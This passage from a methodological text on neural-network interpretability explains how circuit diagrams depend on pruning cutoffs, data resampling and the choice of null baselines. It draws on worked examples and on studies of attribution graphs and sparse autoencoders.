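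The share of variance an axis explains is a useful description, but it doesn't test whether the pattern is real. The axis that perfectly separates the noise points explains only about 1% of their variance, while an arc from a random walk can account for most of the walk's variance. The measure has no direct equivalent in t-SNE or UMAP, whose axes are not directions in the original data. For those maps, the software described in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* displays how distances are distorted.

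Comparison with a randomized network can rule out explanations that testing on held-out points cannot. For example, activations from a network with random weights could still separate new film reviews by sentiment, because positive and negative reviews use different words. Individual words help less in separating true sentences from false ones, such as those about whether Paris is in France, if every city and country appears equally often in both groups. For the helix, a more informative comparison would randomize only the layers after the embeddings, as in the place-name experiment. If the circles still appeared for held-out numbers, they would come from the embeddings.

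## Circuit diagrams: what pruning removes

To make a circuit diagram, researchers score every component or connection of a network by its influence on the output, drop those below a cutoff, group the rest and name the groups. The diagram may contain a dozen boxes from a graph with millions of connections, so the explanation researchers draw from it can depend heavily on what they dropped.

### How an attribution graph becomes a diagram

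In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, Anthropic's diagrams of how a language model arrives at a particular next token. The team first trains a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, whose latents approximate what the model's neurons compute. The graph for a prompt has four kinds of nodes: input tokens, active latents, candidate next tokens, and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge's weight is the direct contribution of one node to another.

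Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting table of shares A.
2. Multiply the shares along every path from a node to the output, and add up the paths. The matrix A + A² + A³ + … does this for all nodes at once, because A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. The sum for a node is its influence.
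3. Keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total.
4. Keep the strongest edges among them that account for about 98% of the remaining influence.

This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary and say they made it by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. They show its effect on a prompt where the model completes an acronym:

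| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for. Pruned nodes and error nodes both count against it.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so readers can't trace the computation back past them. When the team gave a model a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused. The original method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws information from. For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because a latent was active on option B, but not how the model identified B as the right answer. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits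 Thread added a way to break down this part of the computation.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make a readable diagram, researchers pick the nodes that interest them, merge similar ones into "supernodes" and name these by hand. For example, Ameisen and colleagues merge three latents that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters for an acronym. No automatic grouping method covered every case, and they describe the process as "inherently somewhat subjective".

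They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as latents that recognize a maths problem. The 80% therefore applies to the pruned graph, not to the simplified diagram that most readers look at.

### Two cutoffs, two stories

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country that contains Lyon is" with "Paris". In this invented graph, two latents, FRANCE and SAY A CAPITAL, lie between the words of the prompt and the output. Each edge's score is the percentage of the influence on "Paris" that passes along it. The scores add up to 173 because influence that passes along two edges counts twice. As in the real procedure, we keep edges, strongest first, until their combined share of the total score reaches the cutoff.

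| Edge | Score | Running share | Kept at 65% | Kept at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANCE → "Paris" | 38 | 22% | Yes | Yes |
| SAY A CAPITAL → "Paris" | 35 | 42% | Yes | Yes |
| "capital" → SAY A CAPITAL | 27 | 58% | Yes | Yes |
| "Lyon" → "Paris" | 20 | 69% | Yes | Yes |
| "Lyon" → FRANCE | 19 | 80% | No | Yes |
| "country" → FRANCE | 11 | 87% | No | No |
| Error → FRANCE | 8 | 91% | No | No |
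| Error → "Paris" | 7 | 95% | No | No |
| "country" → SAY A CAPITAL | 5 | 98% | No | No |
| Error → SAY A CAPITAL | 3 | 100% | No | No |

At the 65% threshold, "Lyon" connects only to "Paris", so the model seems to have memorized the pair, and FRANCE has no visible source. At 70%, "Lyon" also connects to FRANCE, which connects to "Paris", and this looks like two-step reasoning. The edges that separate these interpretations score 20 and 19. Both diagrams hide the error nodes, which supply 18% of the influence on "Paris".

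Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured how much real attribution graphs depend on the cutoffs. For each of 50 short factual prompts, Parekh pruned one graph from Gemma-2-2B with nine combinations of node and edge cutoffs. Circuits from the same graph had an average pairwise Jaccard index (the edges two circuits share divided by the edges that appear in either) of 0.33. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about half their edges. Parekh deliberately paired strict node cutoffs with lenient edge cutoffs and the reverse, so nearby settings would probably agree more.

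Parekh also reports results for another three settings, each a looser version of the one before. Only 2.5% of edges survived all three, while 73% survived just one. The edges that survived all three are just those that survived the strictest setting, which kept 625 edges while the loosest kept about 25,000, so the low overlap is less alarming than it sounds. Those 625 edges still carried 78% of the total edge weight.

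### How much circuits vary with the data

An attribution graph explains one prompt, but many researchers want a circuit for a whole task. A common method is EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It uses pairs of prompts such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and estimates how much the output would change if an edge carried its activation from the other prompt. The estimate moves from one prompt to the other in K small steps:

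score = (total change in the edge's activation) × (average gradient over the K steps)

The method averages these scores over many pairs and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the resulting circuits are. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on up to three standard tasks. To simulate chance variation in data collection, they drew 100 new datasets from the original with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others left out, and reran the whole circuit search on each. They also tested paraphrased prompts and new prompts from a similar source.

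| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from a similar source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. An index of 0.561 means that two equally large circuits share about 72% of their edges. The rows are not quite comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement. The Llama circuits it tabulated had errors of around 0.75 on that task, so leaving it out may partly explain the low error in the last row.

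Some of the instability comes from the model itself. When the team calculated each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small, it varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the quicker gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The method's settings also mattered. In one task, the Llama model had to complete a date range with a later year. The method found 28 edges under one group of settings and 10 under another, and the two circuits shared only three edges. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer either. On another task, the two circuits shared only one edge, but that result is less informative because both disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of inputs.

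Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

Better estimates can reduce some of this variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, whereas EAP-IG spreads the total change evenly across the steps. Across several GPT-2 and Pythia models, the new method's circuits were at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's.

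Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. A diagram titled "the subject-verb agreement circuit" could therefore be an average of two circuits that the model never uses together. Resampling might not reveal this, because an average over the same mixture of templates can be stable.

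### Many circuits that fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether a network's behaviour determines a single circuit even when sampling is not a problem (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is so small that they could try every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. When the team read the neurons as logic gates, these circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

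They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for each inside the network. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons so that intervening on a step had the same effect as intervening on its matching neurons, and both algorithms had perfect matches.

The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on up to four tasks at once lowered the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches also find many incompatible explanations in random networks, so a perfect fit doesn't show that training built the mechanism in the diagram.

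These counts may exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if the only difference is one extra edge, and two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The networks are also tiny compared with language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove some candidates, but in their experiments more than one remained.

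More sampling cannot single out one circuit. The XOR network has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, and all 85 circuits give the right answer on every one. Similarly, diagrams showing only A or only B, the two interchangeable components in the first section, would both remain perfect after a million inputs. A method that breaks ties in a fixed way might choose A every time, which would give a Jaccard index of 1 and make the choice look certain.

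Switching off components together can reveal routes that single tests miss. Switching off A or B alone changes nothing, but switching off both removes the behaviour, so an accurate diagram would show both routes. In a larger network, researchers can test only some of the combinations, since 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs.

### From pass or fail to confidence sequences

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests of a circuit:

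- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often.
- **Independence:** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path. The team used a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

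They applied the tests to two artificial circuits that researchers had built into networks and to four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identifying an indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
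| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so passing means only that the test detected no flaw. A bad circuit can pass if there are too few prompts, and a good one can fail over a trivial flaw if there are enough. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared circuits with random ones and concluded that the discovered circuits were far from random, although two could lose 20% of their edges with little effect.

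*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) estimates how well a circuit works instead of passing or failing it. A researcher states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, then repeatedly draws one of each at random and scores the result from 0 to 1. For example, the researcher might copy the circuit's activations from an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt and score how much of the original behaviour returns, which Asiaee calls recovery.

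After each draw, the method updates an interval around the average score. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so a researcher who keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true average. In the simplest version, the interval after n draws extends on either side of the average by

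√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

With δ = 0.05, the error allowances δₙ for all possible sample sizes add up to 5%. After 2,000 draws, the interval is the average ± 0.070, compared with ± 0.030 from the same inequality if the sample size is fixed in advance. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary reduced the margin to about ± 0.005 in Asiaee's test of GPT-2 small.

That test used five circuits for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The largest circuit had 13 attention heads and an average recovery of 0.972, and 357 draws were enough to certify that the circuit's true recovery was at least 0.95. A circuit with three heads reached 0.964, so high recovery is weak evidence that a diagram needs all 13 heads.

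If a researcher scores K circuits and shows the best one, the interval also has to allow for that selection. Asiaee's simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which replaces δ with δ/K for every circuit. All K intervals then hold simultaneously with 95% probability, including the one for the best circuit. The margin of ± 0.070 grows to ± 0.072 for five circuits and ± 0.081 for 1,000. K has to include every circuit the researcher scored on those data, even the abandoned ones. After an automated search, it is often easier to evaluate the best circuit on new prompts.

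A certificate applies only to the interventions the researcher declared. In a network for recognizing digits, Asiaee removed half the units in one layer and swapped some of the remaining activations between images. The reduced network gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

A perfect score doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that can produce the output. Suppose the score is how often the output survives when everything outside the circuit is switched off. If component A and component B can each produce the output alone, a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B would both score perfectly.

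### The case for pruned diagrams

Nobody can follow a graph with a million edges, so some pruning is unavoidable. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the model. Their graph for 36 + 59 showed separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the latents for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the tens digit. Suppressing the latents for the 9 gave 91, though by the same logic it should have given 92. The team warns against reading too much into such numbers.

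A broader test supports the method. Across 20 prompts, the team switched off every latent in the graph and compared the effect on later latents with the influence shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, so the approach does not depend on a single laboratory's tools. But replicating the method doesn't confirm any particular diagram.

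Some of the interventions are also weaker tests than they appear. The team holds the attention patterns fixed, which makes the direct effect of one latent on the next almost certain to match the graph, so only the later, indirect effects really test it. In the case studies, the team usually changed whole groups of latents and reported the range of layers with the largest effect, which can exaggerate the result.

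Interventions are most useful when they distinguish between rival diagrams. In the Lyon example, suppressing FRANCE while leaving the direct edge alone would show how much the answer depends on the two-step route. A researcher who saw only the 65% diagram might not think to trace FRANCE back to "Lyon", because that diagram omits the edge between them.

### What to print with a circuit diagram

The caption should state what share of the behaviour the final diagram explains, after manual grouping and selection, and how the researcher calculated it. The five edges in the 70% Lyon diagram hold 80% of the total edge score, but only 66% of the influence on "Paris" travels along complete paths from the prompt to the output. In the 65% diagram, the share travelling along complete paths drops to 47%. A grey box marked "everything else", with its own percentage, would make the unexplained share hard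 to overlook.

A small curve beside the diagram can show how the share explained changes with the cutoff. For the acronym prompt, the share would rise from 58% with 27 nodes to 87% with 236. The diagram can show edges that survive every reasonable cutoff as solid lines and fade the rest, so readers can see which edges depend on the choice of cutoff. The cutoffs for nodes and edges should vary separately, because if they only become stricter together, the solid lines will reproduce the strictest diagram.

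Readers also need to know how well random circuits of the same size perform. Parekh kept only the edges that survived all the settings and copied the activations of their nodes from one prompt into another with a different answer. Over 20 prompts, this shifted the output 57% as far towards the other answer as copying every node in the combined graph did. Copying the same number of random nodes shifted it 20% as far, so the circuit did much better than chance, but readers who saw only the 57% would give it too much credit. When a diagram is presented as a route through the network, the random circuits should also contain complete paths from input to output, because a circuit without one would fail for a trivial reason.

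## Null baselines: what to compare a finding with

Randomized networks are one kind of null baseline, a comparison in which the claimed structure is missing. Each null removes something different, so a finding can beat one null but not another. The sentiment probes on BERT, for example, easily beat guessing but did not beat randomized networks.

### Eight nulls

| Null | What stays the same | Question it answers |
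|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | All activations, and the number of examples with each label | Could chance produce this result? |
| Random directions | All activations | Is this direction better than an arbitrary one? |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Are single neurons special, or would any axes do? |
| All weights randomized | The architecture and the input text | Did the result require training? |
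| Only the layers after the embeddings randomized | The architecture, the text and the learned embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Early training checkpoints | The architecture and the text | When did the pattern appear? |
| Dictionary with frozen random parts | The trained model and its activations | Does the score depend on what the SAE learned? |
| Shuffled explanations | The latents, the test texts and the judge | Does a label fit its own latent better than others? |

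*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which null a study used, because beating a null is evidence only against the explanation that null tests. Shuffled labels are the easiest null to beat, since even a probe on a random network often beats them.

A null that works for one kind of claim can be useless for another. For example, one null rotates the activations by multiplying every activation vector by the same random orthogonal matrix Q. This changes the axes but not the geometry, since (Qx)·(Qy) = x·y. A standard linear probe can rotate its weights in the same way and get the same accuracy, so no such probe can beat this null. The null does work for claims about single neurons, because each new axis is a mixture of all the old ones. If the new axes give equally coherent lists of top-activating texts, as random directions in BERT did, the lists are not evidence that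 the neurons are special.

Some models, such as Pythia, have public checkpoints from early in training. If a pattern is already there at step 0, training did not create it. If it appears later, a researcher can check whether the model gained the related ability at about the same time.

To build a shuffled-explanation baseline, the researcher gives each latent another latent's label and scores the labels again. If half the test texts activate the latent, accuracy should drop to about 50%, though it may stay higher if the labels are vague. For example, one latent in a randomized model fired on the letters "lat", but its label began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which would fit almost any latent.

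Paulo and colleagues use a related comparison in one of their scores. They measure how much better a language model predicts a text when it sees the real label than when it sees a fixed dummy label:

log p(text | label) − log p(text | dummy label)

A good label should raise this difference more for texts that activate the latent than for texts that don't. Replacing the dummy with another latent's label would make the comparison stricter, because it would also show whether the label is specific to that latent.

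### The Monte Carlo p-value

As the first section explained, B null runs give this p-value:

p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe on a trained network has an accuracy of 84%, and probes on 3 of 100 randomized networks reach 84% or more. The p-value is (1 + 3) / 101, or about 0.040. If probes on 5 of the randomized networks had reached 84%, the p-value would be about 0.059.

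The formula adds 1 because the trained network counts as one of the draws. With 20 randomized networks there are 21 scores. If the trained network were no different from the rest, each score would be equally likely to be the highest, so the trained network would rank first by luck once in 21 times. 20 null runs are therefore enough for p = 0.048. Without the added 1, the p-value would be zero whenever no null run matched the trained network's score, which would imply that the result could not have happened by luck.

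The test is valid for any B, but a small B makes it easy to miss a real difference. With 20 runs, a single match raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. If a random network has a 1% chance of matching the trained one, 20 runs will include no match about 82% of the time. With 100 runs, the p-value stays below 0.05 for up to four matches, so the test detects the difference more than 99% of the time.

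With a small B, the p-value also can't get low enough to pass a correction for multiple tests. A Bonferroni correction over 26 layers requires a p-value of about 0.0019 or lower, which takes at least 519 null runs. Recording only the most extreme layer's value in each run, as in the permutation test for the best probe, removes the need for this correction.

Most null runs take little compute. Rotating the activations or randomizing one block takes no more than one pass of the texts through the network. Null runs for SAEs take much more because each requires training a new dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor for each SAE, so 20 null runs would take ten days. For their main comparisons, they trained three copies of each version. Three null runs cannot give a Monte Carlo p-value below 0.25, so they used t-tests, which assume roughly normal scores.

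### Sparse autoencoders on randomized language models

Heap and colleagues tested whether common SAE scores differ between trained and random language models. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

| Version | Token embeddings | Weights of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
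| Everything re-randomized | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
| Layers re-randomized | Learned | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
| Noise control | New noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, and 32 latents were active on each token. The team sampled 100 latents per SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each one from the examples that activated it most strongly. In a test called fuzzing, the team then gave the same model excerpts with certain words marked and had it judge, from the label alone, whether the marked words activated the latent.

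In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest model, where the randomized versions scored lower. The team got similar results when it trained the SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models and when it changed the dictionary size for a third.

The noise control helps explain the overlap. It has learned weights but scored near chance because a word's embedding changed every time the word appeared. The randomized versions, which have no learned layers but give each word a fixed starting embedding, scored well. Learned layers were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score, while consistent embeddings made a large difference.

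A random network can easily produce latents for single words. At step 0, one latent in the largest model fired on "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, student essays or vehicle documents. In a re-randomized version, the latent for "lat" fired on "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. These latents are coherent and predictable, but they reflect spelling more than meaning. The trained model also had such latents, including one in its first layer that fired on "Security".

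Heap and colleagues also suggest why an SAE can find sparse structure in a random network. Suppose each embedding is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. If a random layer multiplies this by a matrix W, the result is Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active, so there is still sparse structure for an SAE to find. In small experiments, random layers with a nonlinear step seemed to make some inputs sparser. The team leaves open whether random language models mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

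How researchers draw the random weights also matters. On several measures, the re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and the re-randomized versions keep the trained size. Researchers who compare the trained model only with step 0 could therefore mistake a difference in scale for learned structure.

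### Token entropy

One measure did separate the trained model from the randomized ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took its strongest examples and calculated the share of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. If pₜ is the share for token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that splits its activation equally among eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

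In the trained models, average entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as we would expect if later latents respond to broader ideas. In the randomized models, it was usually lower and did not rise across layers.

The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of meaning. Plotting entropy against the fuzzing score for individual latents in the largest model is more informative. In the randomized versions, latents that fired on many tokens tended to have labels that predicted them badly. The trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels. An average score does not reveal these latents, because single-word latents score well too.

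Entropy is still a rough measure. A latent that fires on "papers" only when the text is about academic work has an entropy of zero, although the model must use context to tell academic papers from sandpaper. Heap and colleagues present entropy as a proof of concept, not as a direct measure of abstraction.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and restricted what the SAE could learn in three ways. In the first version, the dictionary directions were random and never changed. In the second, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, random weights determined which inputs would activate each latent, and training could adjust only the thresholds and the directions.

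The team compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on several measures. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as reviews of different products, and measures how accurately a classifier can sort new texts using only that latent. Causal editing swaps some latents between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still complete a sentence about the language of Paris with "French".

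Taking the best frozen version for each measure, the scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The results for one SAE design at layer 12 show that different versions supplied the best scores:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
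| Directions kept near random starts | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation patterns frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single frozen version came close to the fully trained SAEs on every measure. Choosing the best one for each measure is a sensible way to set a demanding baseline for a new SAE, but it makes the frozen versions look stronger than any one of them is. Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which overstates their results. In their own tests, across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, though the differences were often small.

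The causal editing scores are close partly because of how they are calculated. Each score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, so it scores about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Near-ties in those two layers are therefore uninformative, but the scores at layer 12 are high enough for a meaningful comparison.

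The SAE whose directions stay near their random starts is also less random than it sounds, and it can learn a good deal. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but turning one 37 degrees towards a feature can give it a similarity of about 0.6 to that feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, and most of the performance remained. Sparse probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

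Chance matches, which are common in a dictionary of 73,728 latents, also raise sparse probing scores. When the classifier could use five latents, the fully trained SAE in the table scored 0.85 and the best frozen version scored 0.80, a wider gap than with one latent.

### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions. The team then trained four SAE designs on them, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

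In the more realistic version of the data, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

Feature frequency can explain the mismatch between these percentages. Given the range of frequencies the team used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly every rare feature. The SAEs did learn true features, but mostly the common ones. A dictionary of random directions would recover essentially none, because two random directions in 100 dimensions almost never have a similarity as high as 0.8.

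When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance. SAEs therefore don't always fail, but TopK did not repeat this success on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the fully trained one.

### Measures that favour trained models

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) also compared SAEs on a trained and an untrained model, using layer 10 of Pythia-1B and a wider set of tests. SAEs on the trained model did much better at sparse probing. SAEs on the untrained model did about as well as reading single activations directly, or worse, so they did not seem to isolate abstract concepts.

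The trained model also did much better on a test of removing unwanted correlations. In this test, a classifier learns to identify professions from biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researcher then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves on balanced data.

The untrained model did better on one test, which measures whether switching off the latents for one class harms only the probe for that class. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because probes on the untrained model are less accurate to begin with. The same warning applies to the test with professions, where the trained model did better.

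A probe that could use all the activations was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one, so some of the SAEs' advantage in sparse probing may come from the activations they were given. The sparse probing result is good evidence that training matters, but weaker evidence that the SAE itself found the right units.

The trained model scored only slightly higher on auto-interpretability, which broadly agrees with Heap and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference may come from the scoring method, since their judge had to recognize whole texts that activate the latent. This could matter because, as Paulo and colleagues explain, a label that names the right words but misses the context can do well at fuzzing and worse at recognizing whole texts. Fuzzing would therefore favor single-word latents. The scoring method is probably not the full explanation,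 because Heap and colleagues also tried whole texts and again found similar scores for trained and randomized models.

Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer language models from random ones, and SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case because its concepts are often rare and tied to particular words. Chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the same way.

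Unlike a random model, a trained model can predict text, so a score that is nearly the same for both is insensitive to a very large difference between them. Such a score is not evidence for or against learned features, so the similar scores do not show that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both limit their conclusions to the scores. The null baseline does not show that a particular latent is meaningless, but anyone who claims that it is meaningful needs other evidence.

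### Nulls that are too weak or too strong

A null is too weak if it leaves out something researchers already know. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, argues that this is common in studies of brain networks. The cortex is known to have clusters of closely connected regions and some regions with unusually many connections. Many proposed discoveries follow from these two facts. For example, a network with connected clusters will usually also be a "small world", with many triangles of connected regions and short routes between distant ones. Testing for a small world against a random network without clusters will therefore almost always give a positive result, but only because of the clusters researchers already knew about.

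Rubinov calls this a circular analysis of knowledge, to distinguish it from double dipping, in which noise is mistaken for an effect. More data would not help, because the pattern is real and will replicate. The remedy is to compare the finding with a benchmark model that reproduces everything already known and is otherwise as random as possible.

A toy brain network illustrates the difference. Rubinov tested whether it contained an unusually strong "controllable core", a group of regions that a small stimulus can activate:

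| Null networks keep | Typical score | 95% interval | Score of the toy network | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of connections per region | 2.72 | 2.62 to 2.88 | 3.02 | < 0.01 |
| Number of connections and clusters | 3.00 | 2.87 to 3.12 | 3.02 | 0.36 |

The core stands out against the weaker null but not against the benchmark. Adding clusters to the null networks raised the typical score from 2.72 to 3.00, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. The p-value of 0.36 does not by itself prove that the core is redundant.

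Rubinov evaluated studies from five recent years of ten journals and found at least one such analysis in 56% of them. Rubinov also estimated that the problem had affected more than 3,000 papers over a decade, but this is a rough extrapolation. Rubinov did not assess how many main conclusions would change, and some of the analyses may have been side issues. Researchers may also disagree about what counts as established knowledge. Rubinov acknowledges, for instance, that vision research has no agreed benchmark model.

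Randomizing a language model's embeddings along with its layers can make a null too weak in the same way. The place-name probe would easily do better on the trained model than on this network, since random embeddings contain no geography. To support a claim about the layers, the probe has to do better than it does on a network with random layers and the learned embeddings, which already contain much of the geography.

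A null can also be too strong if it keeps the thing being tested. If a researcher used a checkpoint from 99% of the way through training as the null, almost every finding would fail the comparison, because that checkpoint has already learned nearly everything. The SAE whose directions can turn by 37 degrees has a milder form of this problem, since some of its performance may come from learning.

How strict the null baseline should be depends on the claim. If a caption reads "this latent responds to positive words", comparing the latent with random latents of similar activity may be enough. If it reads "this latent represents the reviewer's opinion", the null should keep the individual words, because otherwise a latent that only detects the word "wonderful" would pass.

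A researcher could build a null baseline by shuffling a latent's activations among occurrences of the same token. This preserves the latent's average activation on each token but removes any dependence on context. For example, a latent labelled "academic writing" might fire on "papers". If it fires as strongly when the text is about sandpaper as when it is about student essays, the shuffle will barely change how well the label predicts its activity. If it depends on the academic context, the label will predict its activity less well after the shuffle. The method needs tokens that occur many times in different contexts, and it doesn't test whether the model uses the latent.

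## Reporting the analyses that were not shown

A finding can beat a well-chosen null baseline and still mislead if the researcher chose the analysis settings after seeing the data. The figure shows the result for only one set of settings, so readers can't tell how much it would change with others.

### How a single test can mislead

Suppose a latent has nothing to do with sentiment. A researcher plots its activations on short, medium and long film reviews, and the gap between favourable and unfavourable reviews is largest for the long ones. A plausible explanation is that long reviews give the model more context, so the researcher tests only those and reports the p-value. But the researcher would have tested the short reviews if their gap had been the largest. The reported result is always the most extreme of three, so the chance of a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

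Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that choosing a single test after seeing the data is more common than fishing, where someone runs many tests and reports the best. Researchers accused of fishing often reply that they ran only one test. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that a p-value also depends on which tests the researcher would have run on different data.

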